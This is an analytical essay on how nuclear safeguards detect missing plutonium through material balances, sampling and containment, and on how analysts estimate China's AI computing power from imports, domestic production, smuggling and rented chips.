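Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg, including measured waste. The books show that 600 kg should be left. Staff then stop the plant, clean out the equipment, measure everything and find 590 kg, so 10 kg is unaccounted for.

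If a plant handles only whole items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the recorded amount minus the amount found should be exactly zero. Any other result means that someone has made a mistake or taken something. A register of AI chips would be this kind of account. For liquids and powders, the result is almost never zero, even when nobody has taken anything. It can also be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

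To decide how much missing material matters, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kg. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. The last column below shows the IAEA's usual goals for detecting a diversion (the removal of material from peaceful use), as described by Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*

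| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium oxide and other pure compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

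Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and at least 20 per cent of highly enriched uranium.

A state that had secretly prepared everything else could turn separated plutonium into weapon parts in less than the month the goal allows.

### Sampling, seals and cameras

Plant operators keep the accounts, and inspectors check them. They compare the plant's records with the state's reports, then measure a random sample of the stock. If a store holds *N* containers and a state would have to empty *D* of them to get a significant quantity, the IAEA finds the number to check from

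n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

where *β* is the chance of missing every empty container that the agency is willing to accept. Take a store of 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state could get 8 kg by emptying four cans. To have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the four, inspectors must check 438 cans. For a 50 per cent chance they need 160.

The state could instead take 8 grams from every can. Each can would then be short by only 0.4 per cent, too little for a quick radiation test to detect. Inspectors therefore use the quick test on many cans and send samples from a few to a laboratory for more precise analysis.

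Seals and cameras reduce the amount of measuring. Inspectors can seal a container of powder after measuring it, and if the seal is intact a year later, they need not measure it again. Some seals have a fibre-optic loop and record every opening. Cameras record movements while the inspectors are away. In effect, a seal turns a quantity of powder into an item that inspectors can count. But a broken seal does not prove that any material is missing, so inspectors have to measure the contents again to find out.

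A state that wants to steal from its own plant can falsify the records, so that the books balance but some cans hold less than their labels claim. Sampling is meant to catch this. The state can also keep honest records, let the theft show up as material unaccounted for, and hope everyone blames measurement error. Whether that works depends on how large the error is.

### How large a loss the balance can detect

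The inspectors first choose an alarm level, the amount of missing material that will make them investigate. Even if nobody has taken anything, measurement error makes the result of the balance vary around zero, typically by about one standard error, written σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an alarm level of 1.645σ gives a false-alarm probability of 5 per cent.

Now suppose that someone has taken an amount *L*. The results vary around *L* instead of zero. For 95 per cent of them to exceed the alarm level, *L* must lie another 1.645σ above it:

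L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

A loss must therefore be about 3.3 times the standard error before the accounts will reliably reveal it.

The IAEA's standard figure for measurement error at a plutonium reprocessing plant is 1 per cent. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and draws up one balance at the end of the year, this gives a standard error of 80 kg. The alarm level is then about 132 kg and the detection limit about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

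| Plutonium taken in a year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16 | 50% |
| 200 kg | 25 | 80% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

If a state took enough plutonium for one bomb, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5 to 6 per cent, so the annual balance is practically useless for detecting a theft of that size.

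Plants of this size exist. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a critic of the plutonium industry, cites a 1990 calculation by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that put the limit at 246 kg for the Rokkasho plant in Japan. The IAEA had used the same formula to set a relaxed target for large plants, because it accepted that it could not meet the 8 kg goal there. By 1991 it had dropped the relaxed target. Lyman thinks the agency may have done this to hide an embarrassing number, though some people took it as a move to stricter standards.

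The measurement error in kilograms grows with the amount of material a plant handles, but the amount needed for a bomb is fixed. With an error of 1 per cent, which is very good by the standards of the CIA's estimates of Soviet spending, an annual balance could reliably detect the loss of 8 kg only at a plant that handled 243 kg a year or less.

Inspectors could also lower the alarm level and accept more false alarms. Lyman recommends this, arguing that people have accepted far more sensitive airport checks since the attacks of September 2001. But even if the agency accepted a false alarm in one balance out of five, the detection limit would fall only to about 199 kg. The IAEA's glossary gives 1 per cent as its example of a suitable false-alarm rate, which would raise the limit to about 318 kg.

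### Three replies to the detection limit

The plant could close its balance more often. With monthly balances, only 667 kg would pass through between balances, and the limit would fall to about 22 kg. With weekly balances, the limit would be about 5 kg, less than one significant quantity.

These figures leave out the plutonium that stays in the tanks and pipes. It takes about a week to stop a large plant, clean it out and measure everything, so no operator could do this every week. Operators instead estimate the stock while the plant is running, a method called near-real-time accountancy. Suppose the plant always has 500 kg in process and can measure it to within 1 per cent. Every weekly balance then includes an error of 5 kg in the opening stock and another 5 kg in the closing stock. If the errors are independent, the limit rises from 5 kg back to about 24 kg.

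A thief could also take about 150 grams a week, or 8 kg a year. Adding up the weekly balances would reveal this only if their errors cancelled out, which they don't when an instrument always reads 1 per cent too high. With 52 tests a year at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, a plant with no theft would set off two or three alarms, so inspectors would have to raise the alarm threshold.

A leak at Thorp, the British reprocessing plant at Sellafield, was an unintended test of near-real-time accountancy. In 2001 the plant's operator and European inspectors described the system there as fully operational. In 2005 the operator found that a broken pipe had been leaking dissolved fuel for about nine months. The liquid contained an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, or 24 significant quantities. The plant's safeguards department noticed the discrepancy before any safety instrument detected the leak, but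 only after eight months. The plutonium had not left the building, but eight months would have been far too long to detect a theft.

Better instruments would lower the limit in proportion to the measurement error. An error of 0.5 per cent would halve the limit to 132 kg, but detecting the loss of 8 kg in an annual balance would require an error of about 0.03 per cent. Lyman concludes that little had improved since Miller wrote, because the IAEA's figure for reprocessing plants was still 1 per cent in 2001, as it is in the 2022 glossary. The unchanged figure is only limited evidence, because the agency set these standards in the 1970s as errors that plants could achieve in normal operation, not as measures of how well the best plants perform now. Lyman is more convincing on waste and scrap. The IAEA's standard errors are 4 per cent for scrap and 25 per cent for waste, and the real error for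 badly contaminated scrap at one Japanese site was between 10 and 50 per cent.

The third reply is containment. A thief has to carry the plutonium out past cameras, seals and radiation detectors, and inspectors can notice that without knowing the total. This is the best answer to Miller's calculation, because removing 8 kg has only a 6 per cent chance of causing an alarm in the accounts but may have a much better chance of setting off a detector at the door. How much better is hard to say, because nobody has a formula, as they do for measurement error, for the chance that a state which owns the building will find a way around the cameras. A hostile government would also cooperate less with inspectors. Lyman notes that the designers of Rokkasho's safeguards credited their success mainly to the full cooperation of Japan and the operator, and that the IAEA shares its laboratory there with the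 operator.

Critics have not accepted these replies. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas argued in *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) that the agency still could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material in time. It wanted states to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing plants altogether. This is a sound solution for a state willing to do without such plants, because an inspector can count unopened fuel assemblies.

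### Missing plutonium at Tokai

Japan has had two large discrepancies at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo. The first was at a plant that made reactor fuel from plutonium powder. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operator noticed that powder was sticking to the equipment inside the sealed glove boxes where staff handled it. By 1994 about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. The operator could measure the powder through the box walls, but with an error of about 15 per cent, or 10 kg, which is more than a significant quantity. The IAEA could not rule out theft, so it asked the operator to cut the boxes open.

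The operator refused until an American campaign group made the dispute public. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reported that officials then admitted finding the plutonium as dust in 17 glove boxes. The clean-up cost $100 million, and in November 1996 the operator announced that it had reduced the missing amount to less than 10 kg.

The second discrepancy was at the site's reprocessing plant, which had extracted 6.9 tons of plutonium since 1977, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). In January 2003 the government announced that the plant had received 206 kg less than it should have. Power stations had calculated how much plutonium their used fuel contained, and the plant measured less after dissolving it, so the difference was between sender and receiver, not within the plant's own balance. Two months later the science ministry's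 *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003) explained most of the difference.

| Cause | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Washed from filters into liquid waste without passing through the measuring tank | 106 |
| Radioactive decay in storage before the plant measured it | 29 |
| Stuck to pieces of the metal tubes that had held the fuel | 12 |
| Not explained by a specific cause | 59 |
| Total | 206 |

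The ministry considered 59 kg, about 0.9 per cent of the plutonium processed, a reasonable result given the errors in the measurements and in the power stations' calculations. The IAEA endorsed the revised figures. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, had already said he was confident that nobody had diverted any material. Lyman doubted that anyone could know such precise amounts for waste that is so hard to measure.

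The explanation is plausible and rests on new evidence from the plant, which had sampled its waste tanks and measured the tube fragments with a neutron detector. But the remaining 59 kg, more than seven significant quantities, is consistent with either ordinary measurement error or ordinary error plus a small theft. The IAEA's confidence therefore had to rest partly on its cameras, seals and inspections. The agency had inspected the plant since 1977 but agreed with Japan on random sampling of the waste only in 1996, and the ministry admitted that the corrections had taken too long.

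### The American plutonium balance

The United States has tried to account for all the plutonium it has ever owned for military and government use. In *Plutonium: The First 50 Years* (1996), the U.S. Department of Energy reported a gap of 2.8 metric tons between the country's recorded and measured stocks. The department updated the account in *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012).

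| | Metric tons |
|---|---|
| Produced or acquired, 1944–2009 | 111.7 |
| Removed (weapons used or tested, waste, decay, transfers) | −14.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| Stock according to the books | 97.8 |
| Stock measured | 95.4 |
| Difference | 2.4 |

The difference is about 2 per cent of everything the country produced or acquired, but it equals 300 significant quantities. It fell by 0.4 tons after 1994 because workers recovered plutonium while closing and cleaning out buildings. They recovered 0.3 tons at the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado and 0.1 tons at the Hanford site in Washington state. Of the remainder, the department attributes 0.8 tons to waste that Rocky Flats sent to Idaho in the 1950s and 1960s with labels that understated its plutonium content. It attributes much of the rest to similar understatements and to poor instruments before 1970.

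The waste figures support this up to a point. The department now estimates that its waste contains 9.7 tons of plutonium, while the books record only 7.8 tons as discarded. The extra 1.9 tons would explain most of the gap. However, the Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* gives a preliminary estimate of 12.7 tons, which is 4.9 tons more than the books show and about twice the missing amount. If this estimate is right, the reactors probably made more plutonium than the department recorded, and the gap is small partly because two large errors cancel out.

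The people who drew up this balance had access to every site and to records going back to the 1940s, and nobody was hiding anything from them, but a discrepancy of more than two tons remained. A treaty that limited each country's plutonium would have to allow for errors of this size in past production, even if both governments were honest. Such an error would matter little if each country kept 90 tons, but a great deal if they agreed to keep only five.

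### Correct accounts and complete accounts

All of this tests whether an account is correct, meaning that the declared material is what and where the state says it is. Iraq showed that a correct account can be far from complete. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected its declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without finding any missing. After the Gulf War, the United Nations gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had been done in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

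Iraq's secret programme used material and equipment that did not appear in the accounts. Iraq also planned to seize the highly enriched uranium in its declared reactor fuel, but the war interrupted the plan. Ordinary accounting could have detected that seizure, though perhaps only at the next inspection.

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It then declared its stock of nuclear material, and in March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed the former weapons programme. The IAEA had to judge whether the declaration covered all the material the country had produced over more than a decade without inspections.

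Inspectors studied the enrichment plant's old operating records and worked out how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small enriched product and a large amount of leftover uranium with less uranium-235. Inspectors can calculate the product if they know how much went in and what is left over, but the result is sensitive to small errors. In an invented example, a plant turns 218 tons of natural uranium into 1 ton that is 90 per cent uranium-235 and 217 tons that contain 0.30 per cent. If the true figure for the leftovers is 0.31 per cent, the calculation is wrong by about 22 kg of uranium-235, almost a significant quantity.

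The IAEA eventually judged that South Africa's declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced. It could do so because the government had kept records, answered questions and opened sites that it did not have to open. South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted other countries to believe it, whereas a government that wanted to keep a few bombs would probably have destroyed the records.

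Iraq had a greater effect on the rules. As Baker notes, it had come close to a bomb despite inspections, and governments responded by strengthening the system considerably. In 1993 the IAEA began to look for ways to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that requires states that sign it to report on a wider range of nuclear-related work and let inspectors visit more places. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with cloth and analyse the dust for traces of uranium or plutonium, which may reveal undeclared work. The agency cannot sample air, water and soil across a whole region until its governing board approves the method.

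If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared material in a state with the protocol, it can conclude that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. In the early 2020s it had reached this conclusion for 72 countries, according to Hiroshima for Peace. It was still looking into possible undeclared material in another 60, and 45 had full safeguards but no protocol in force. For these 105 countries, the agency concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful use.

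Even the stronger conclusion has no detection limit. An inspector can calculate the chance of missing a theft of 80 kg from a plant with a known measurement error, but not the chance of missing a secret plant. Lyman reports that the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee the discovery of every secret site. The IAEA relies heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have satellites and spies that it lacks. Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system, which is encouraging, but the record would not include a secret plant that nobody has found.

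## AI computing power: estimating a country's total

China publishes no register of its AI chips, so outsiders have to estimate its total from company accounts, court cases and satellite photographs. Analysts count many kinds of chips as best they can, convert the counts to a common unit and add them up, much as the CIA did with Soviet weapons.

The most detailed public estimate is *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the newsletter ChinaTalk published in April 2026. It put the compute available to Chinese companies at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent confidence in a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The H100 is a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The total covers chips inside China and chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet.

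Later estimates are higher. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total at 4.6 million, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. A month later ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated the rented clusters that can train advanced models at about 1.2 million, and all rented compute at roughly a fifth of China's supply, which implies a total of at least 6 million. Some of the increase must reflect real growth, because Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the world's new computing capacity doubles every nine months. At that rate, a year-old estimate of annual sales is too low by a factor of 2.5.

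### One unit for many chips

To convert a chip into H100-equivalents, analysts divide its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, which is about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. (The bits are the binary digits that store each number. Fewer bits make the arithmetic faster but less precise.) The Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei, counts as about 0.77, and the newer Ascend 950 as about half. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 of the older model and 1.07 million of the newer one in 2026, so a rough conversion is:

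430,000 × 0.77 + 1,070,000 × 0.5 ≈ 866,000

Epoch AI's own figure is 880,000. Fewer than 0.9 million H100-equivalents thus come from 1.5 million chips.

A chip's performance depends on both its peak arithmetic speed and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it moves data between its memory and its arithmetic units. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. The result of Epoch AI's comparison between one of Huawei's best chips and Nvidia's B300 depends greatly on which measure is used.

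| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit operations per second | 2 × 10^15 | 13.5 × 10^15 | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4 | 8 | 2 times |
| Assumed price | $20,000 | $40,000 | |
| 4-bit operations per second per dollar | 0.10 × 10^12 | 0.34 × 10^12 | 3.4 times |
| Gigabytes per second per dollar | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |

The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, is even more uneven, with slow arithmetic but fast memory. According to ChinaTalk, it is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. If each counted as one H100, China's legal imports would rise from about 0.46 million to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. The larger total would be a better guide to how many users Chinese companies could serve,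 while the smaller one would be a better guide to how large a model they could train.

Networking matters most in training, when thousands of chips have to exchange results. Nvidia's H800, another design for the Chinese market, counts as one full H100 even though Nvidia deliberately slowed its connections to other chips. Huawei is strong in networking. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs, which together can do as much arithmetic as about 296 H100s. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, equivalent to about 180 H100s if they are B200s, which count as about 2.5 each. Huawei's system has more total computing power, although its individual chips are slower and it fills 16 racks.

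Actual performance also depends on software. The 910C's rated speed is 77 per cent of an H100's, but McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found it performed 60 per cent as well. At that rate, the 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count would equal 390,000 H100s rather than 499,000.

In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced an index that accounts for computing power, memory, and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. An observer who tracked only 8-bit computing power would have missed much of the growth in what the chips could do.

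### Chips that China bought or made

Legal imports are the easiest component to estimate because the sellers are public companies. Epoch AI divides the revenue that Nvidia and its American competitor AMD report among chip types, since the companies rarely disclose exact sales. ChinaTalk uses these data to estimate China's legal purchases at about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 395,000 to 570,000. Nearly half of that is H20s, which Nvidia sold until April 2025.

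A policy decision could quickly make this figure out of date. In December 2025 the US government announced that it would allow sales of the H200 chip to China, which has about the same arithmetic speed as the H100. The Institute for Progress reports that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March 2026, but then stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. Nvidia later said it had the approvals and would restart production. ChinaTalk left these chips out because nobody had confirmed the orders. Delivering those 250,000 chips alone would have increased China's legal imports by more than half.

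Chinese-made chips add about 904,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of this. Smaller makers publish some sales figures, especially when preparing to go public, but analysts must estimate Huawei's output largely from its supplies.

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip output have varied widely. The US Department of Commerce expected 200,000 chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire treated 800,000 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about 800,000.

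The estimates depend on which part of production limits output. An AI chip contains one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that if SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, devoted all its advanced capacity to Huawei, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will finish only 1.5 million chips in 2026 because it cannot get enough memory. An analyst who looked only at SMIC's factories would repeat the error the Admiralty made in 1909, when it monitored Krupp's output of gun turrets although the supply of armour was limiting how fast ships could be built.

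Factory yield, the share of dies that work, is another source of error. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If a factory's wafers average one fatal defect per 5 square centimetres, scattered at random, the expected yield is e^(−area/5). About 26 per cent of the 910C's dies, at roughly 6.65 square centimetres each, would work, compared with about 45 per cent of the 950's 4-square-centimetre dies. Epoch AI thinks yield is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies. SMIC's real defect rate is uncertain, so knowing how many wafers it processed isn't enough to determine how many working dies it produced.

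Chips counted as "Chinese-made" also contain many foreign components. Heim reports in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million dies for Huawei through a proxy company, enough to provide the computing power of about a million H100s. Huawei also stockpiled foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects it to use up in 2026. Past output is therefore a poor guide to what China could make alone. Epoch AI thinks that with only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

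Sales figures are a partial check on estimates of chip numbers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*, Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to grow by 60 per cent in 2026, to $12 billion. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the number of chips will grow by nearly 90 per cent. Both can be right if the average price per chip falls, which is plausible because half of the chips use a cheaper kind of memory.

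### Smuggled chips

ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers had brought about 452,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 194,000 to 1.35 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher middle estimate of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell models. The two middle estimates differ by much less than the width of either range.

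Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. One starts with cases in which chips left the legal supply chain. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server company Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, although they explicitly allege in the indictment only that $510 million worth reached China. In another, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The known cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the missing chips may be outside China.

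Epoch AI then has to guess how much smuggling remains undiscovered. It assumes that between 10 and 80 per cent has been discovered, with a middle value of 25 per cent. This range is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and no evidence about chips shows which rate is right. For every 100,000 smuggled chips in the known cases, the true total would be 125,000 if 80 per cent had been discovered and a million if 10 per cent had.

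The other estimate starts from the Chinese black market. Reporters in 2024 found between 70 and 100 sellers, and Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each. This gave about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 530,000 from the known diversions. The rough agreement is useful because the two methods use mostly different evidence, although some of the same cases appear in both.

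One new case can change the result. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment became public.

Customs records provide independent evidence consistent with large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such mismatches can have other causes, such as different rules for goods in transit, and a smuggler who deceives both customs services leaves no mismatch.

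### Rented chips and worn-out chips

American rules long allowed Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in foreign data centres even when they could not buy them. ChinaTalk estimated in April that this gave China access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its researcher worked from tender documents and press reports about particular projects, especially a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. He then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered projects.

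The cloud companies know much more than he does. He asked the four largest American ones what share of their computing served Chinese companies, and none would tell him. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) covers who owns chips but not who uses them, so it does not fill this gap.

In April, ChinaTalk wrote that distance made rented chips unsuitable for large training runs. A reader objected that network delays between China and foreign data centres should not matter much for training, and that China's limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. By November ChinaTalk had apparently dropped its earlier view, since it counted rented clusters as a third of the compute that China could use to train its most advanced models. It also cited an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used Blackwell chips for six leading models,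 which they could only have rented or smuggled.

On 16 November 2026 the US government issued a rule that could make this component easier to measure. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 760 H100 chips provide. Data centres that refuse to answer questions about their customers risk being treated as violators. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, and ChinaTalk doubts that the government will enforce it firmly. The rule could also encourage Chinese customers to rent through front companies, which would make the remaining rentals harder to find.

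ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have worn out, and no reliable failure rate for China's chips seems to be public. The effect on the total is probably modest for now because most of the chips are new. The chips that China bought legally before the United States tightened its rules in October 2023 come to about 218,000 H100-equivalents, so the total would fall by less than 8 per cent even if all of them had failed. Smuggled chips may fail sooner because Nvidia will not service them. Retirements will matter more once growth slows.

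### Adding the ranges

ChinaTalk's four components, in thousands of H100-equivalents, add up as follows.

| Component | Low | Middle | High | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 395 | 460 | 570 | 175 |
| Chinese-made chips | 560 | 904 | 1,100 | 540 |
| Smuggled chips | 194 | 452 | 1,345 | 1,151 |
| Rented abroad | 600 | 1,026 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Sum | 1,749 | 2,842 | 4,815 | 3,066 |

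Smuggling and rental account for just over half of the middle estimate but more than three-quarters of the width of the range, so even perfect information about legal imports would barely narrow it. American officials who wanted a better estimate of the total would learn far more from the customer lists of a few cloud companies in Southeast Asia than from Nvidia's accounts.

The sums of the low and high ends are almost exactly ChinaTalk's published range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range is right if all four components tend to be too low together or too high together. If their errors were independent, some would usually cancel out. A rough way to combine independent errors is to square the distance from each middle value to its high end, add the squares and take the square root:

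√(110² + 196² + 893² + 774²) ≈ 1,203

The high end would then be about 4.0 million instead of 4.8 million, and the same calculation puts the low end at about 2.2 million instead of 1.8 million.

The errors are not independent, though. If Chinese companies are better at hiding their activities than analysts assume, the estimates for smuggling and rental are both too low. Both estimates also depend on what journalists uncover in the same few countries. The estimates for legal imports and Chinese-made chips come largely from Epoch AI's data. Every component uses the same conversion to H100s, so adding more components does not cancel an error in that conversion.

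Some errors offset each other. A company that cannot smuggle chips may rent them instead, so rentals may be low when smuggling is high. The 50,000 processors that Megaspeed allegedly cannot account for may be in China, or in Malaysia serving Chinese customers. The total is the same whichever row they are counted in, but an analyst could also count them in both. The right range probably lies between the two calculations.

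*How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, by another researcher and also published by ChinaTalk, worked back from the computing that Chinese AI models need and reached the same figure of 2.8 million chips. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation assumes that 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment, and the researcher considered anything from 10 to 30 per cent possible. With the same demand, 10 per cent would imply 5.6 million chips and 30 per cent about 1.9 million, so the method could have supported almost any figure in the supply estimate's range.

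A reader pointed ChinaTalk to a possible official figure, from a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 10^15 operations). The figure leaves out whether officials measured 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic. If they measured 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 performs about one petaFLOP per second, the total would be equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. If they measured 8-bit arithmetic, it would be equivalent to only about 0.8 million, less than half of ChinaTalk's estimate.

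Many of the people who supply these numbers benefit from particular answers. Nvidia can sell more chips if Washington believes that Huawei will otherwise take over the Chinese market, and McGuire reports that this fear helped to persuade the Trump administration to allow H200 sales. Huawei wants customers to believe in its plans. American AI companies stand to gain from tighter export controls because they compete with Chinese ones. McGuire, ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress all favour tighter controls, but this does not push their estimates in a single direction. Evidence of heavy smuggling raises estimates of China's total, while evidence that Huawei is weak lowers them, and both serve as arguments for tighter controls.

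### Why published ratios differ

Published comparisons of US and Chinese AI computing power range from about 5 to 1 to nearly 50 to 1, mostly because they measure different things. Annual production is what a country's companies make in a year. Installed stock is what its data centres already hold. Accessible compute is installed stock plus what its companies can rent elsewhere.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's known AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch AI's data on such supercomputers and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because outsiders can verify only some of the systems. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

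The Institute for Progress expected the United States to have 21 to 49 times as much newly produced AI computing power as China in 2026, assuming no American exports to China and no smuggling. The low end of the range uses the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the high end uses their much faster 4-bit speed.

| What the comparison covers | Source | United States : China |
|---|---|---|
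| Known AI supercomputers by location, 2025 | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 5 : 1 |
| Compute that ended up in each country since 2022 | Epoch AI | 7 : 1 |
| Compute for training | Institute for Progress, in ServerNews | 16 : 1 |
| Output of Nvidia and Huawei, 2026 | Epoch AI | 26 : 1 |
| All new production, 2026 | Institute for Progress | 21–49 : 1 |

The US lead over China is larger in chip production than in the computing power each country has, because much of China's computing power comes from American chips. In ChinaTalk's April estimate, Chinese-made chips were less than a third of China's total. The term "American" is imprecise, since TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan.

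The ratio of American to Chinese computing power can change threefold depending on which chips are counted as China's, even when the data stay the same. ChinaTalk cites a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents. If 72 per cent of it is in the United States, the Americans have about 14.4 million, which is 16 times China's stock of Chinese-made chips. The ratio falls to 11 when China's legal imports are added, to 8 when smuggled chips are also added, and to 5 when rented chips are included too. A ratio between 9 and 12 therefore fits a count that leaves out rented chips and about half or more of the smuggled ones. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a tenfold lead, which is in this range, but it should probably have used a lower ratio, since rented chips can train models too.

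Two forecasts put Huawei's output of AI computing power at about 4 per cent of Nvidia's, but they rest on different assumptions. McGuire's figure, for 2026, is his aggressive case, in which Huawei makes 2 million chips. His middle case, with 1 million, is under 3 per cent. Epoch AI's middle estimate is just under 4 per cent, with 880,000 H100-equivalents from Huawei and 23 million from Nvidia, and the extremes of its ranges would give only 6 per cent. The two figures are close partly because McGuire assumed more chips from both companies. Feith cites a still lower estimate of 1 to 2 per cent from the Institute for Progress, which compares Huawei with all American production and uses the B300 as its reference chip.

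All these forecasts indicate that Huawei's output in 2026 is a small fraction of Nvidia's. They leave out China's older chips, its imports and everything it rents, so they do not show that China has only 4 per cent as much computing power.

### Money, buildings and electricity as early signs

Chip counts reveal a build-up only after it has happened, while spending plans, construction sites and power connections can reveal it earlier. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also notes that delivered chips may take time to start work, so a count can include chips not yet in use.

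*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large American data centre project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, and that the chips usually arrive near the end. OpenAI needed only 13 months to power the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas. Satellite photographs could therefore reveal most large projects a year or more before they added to the country's total computing power.

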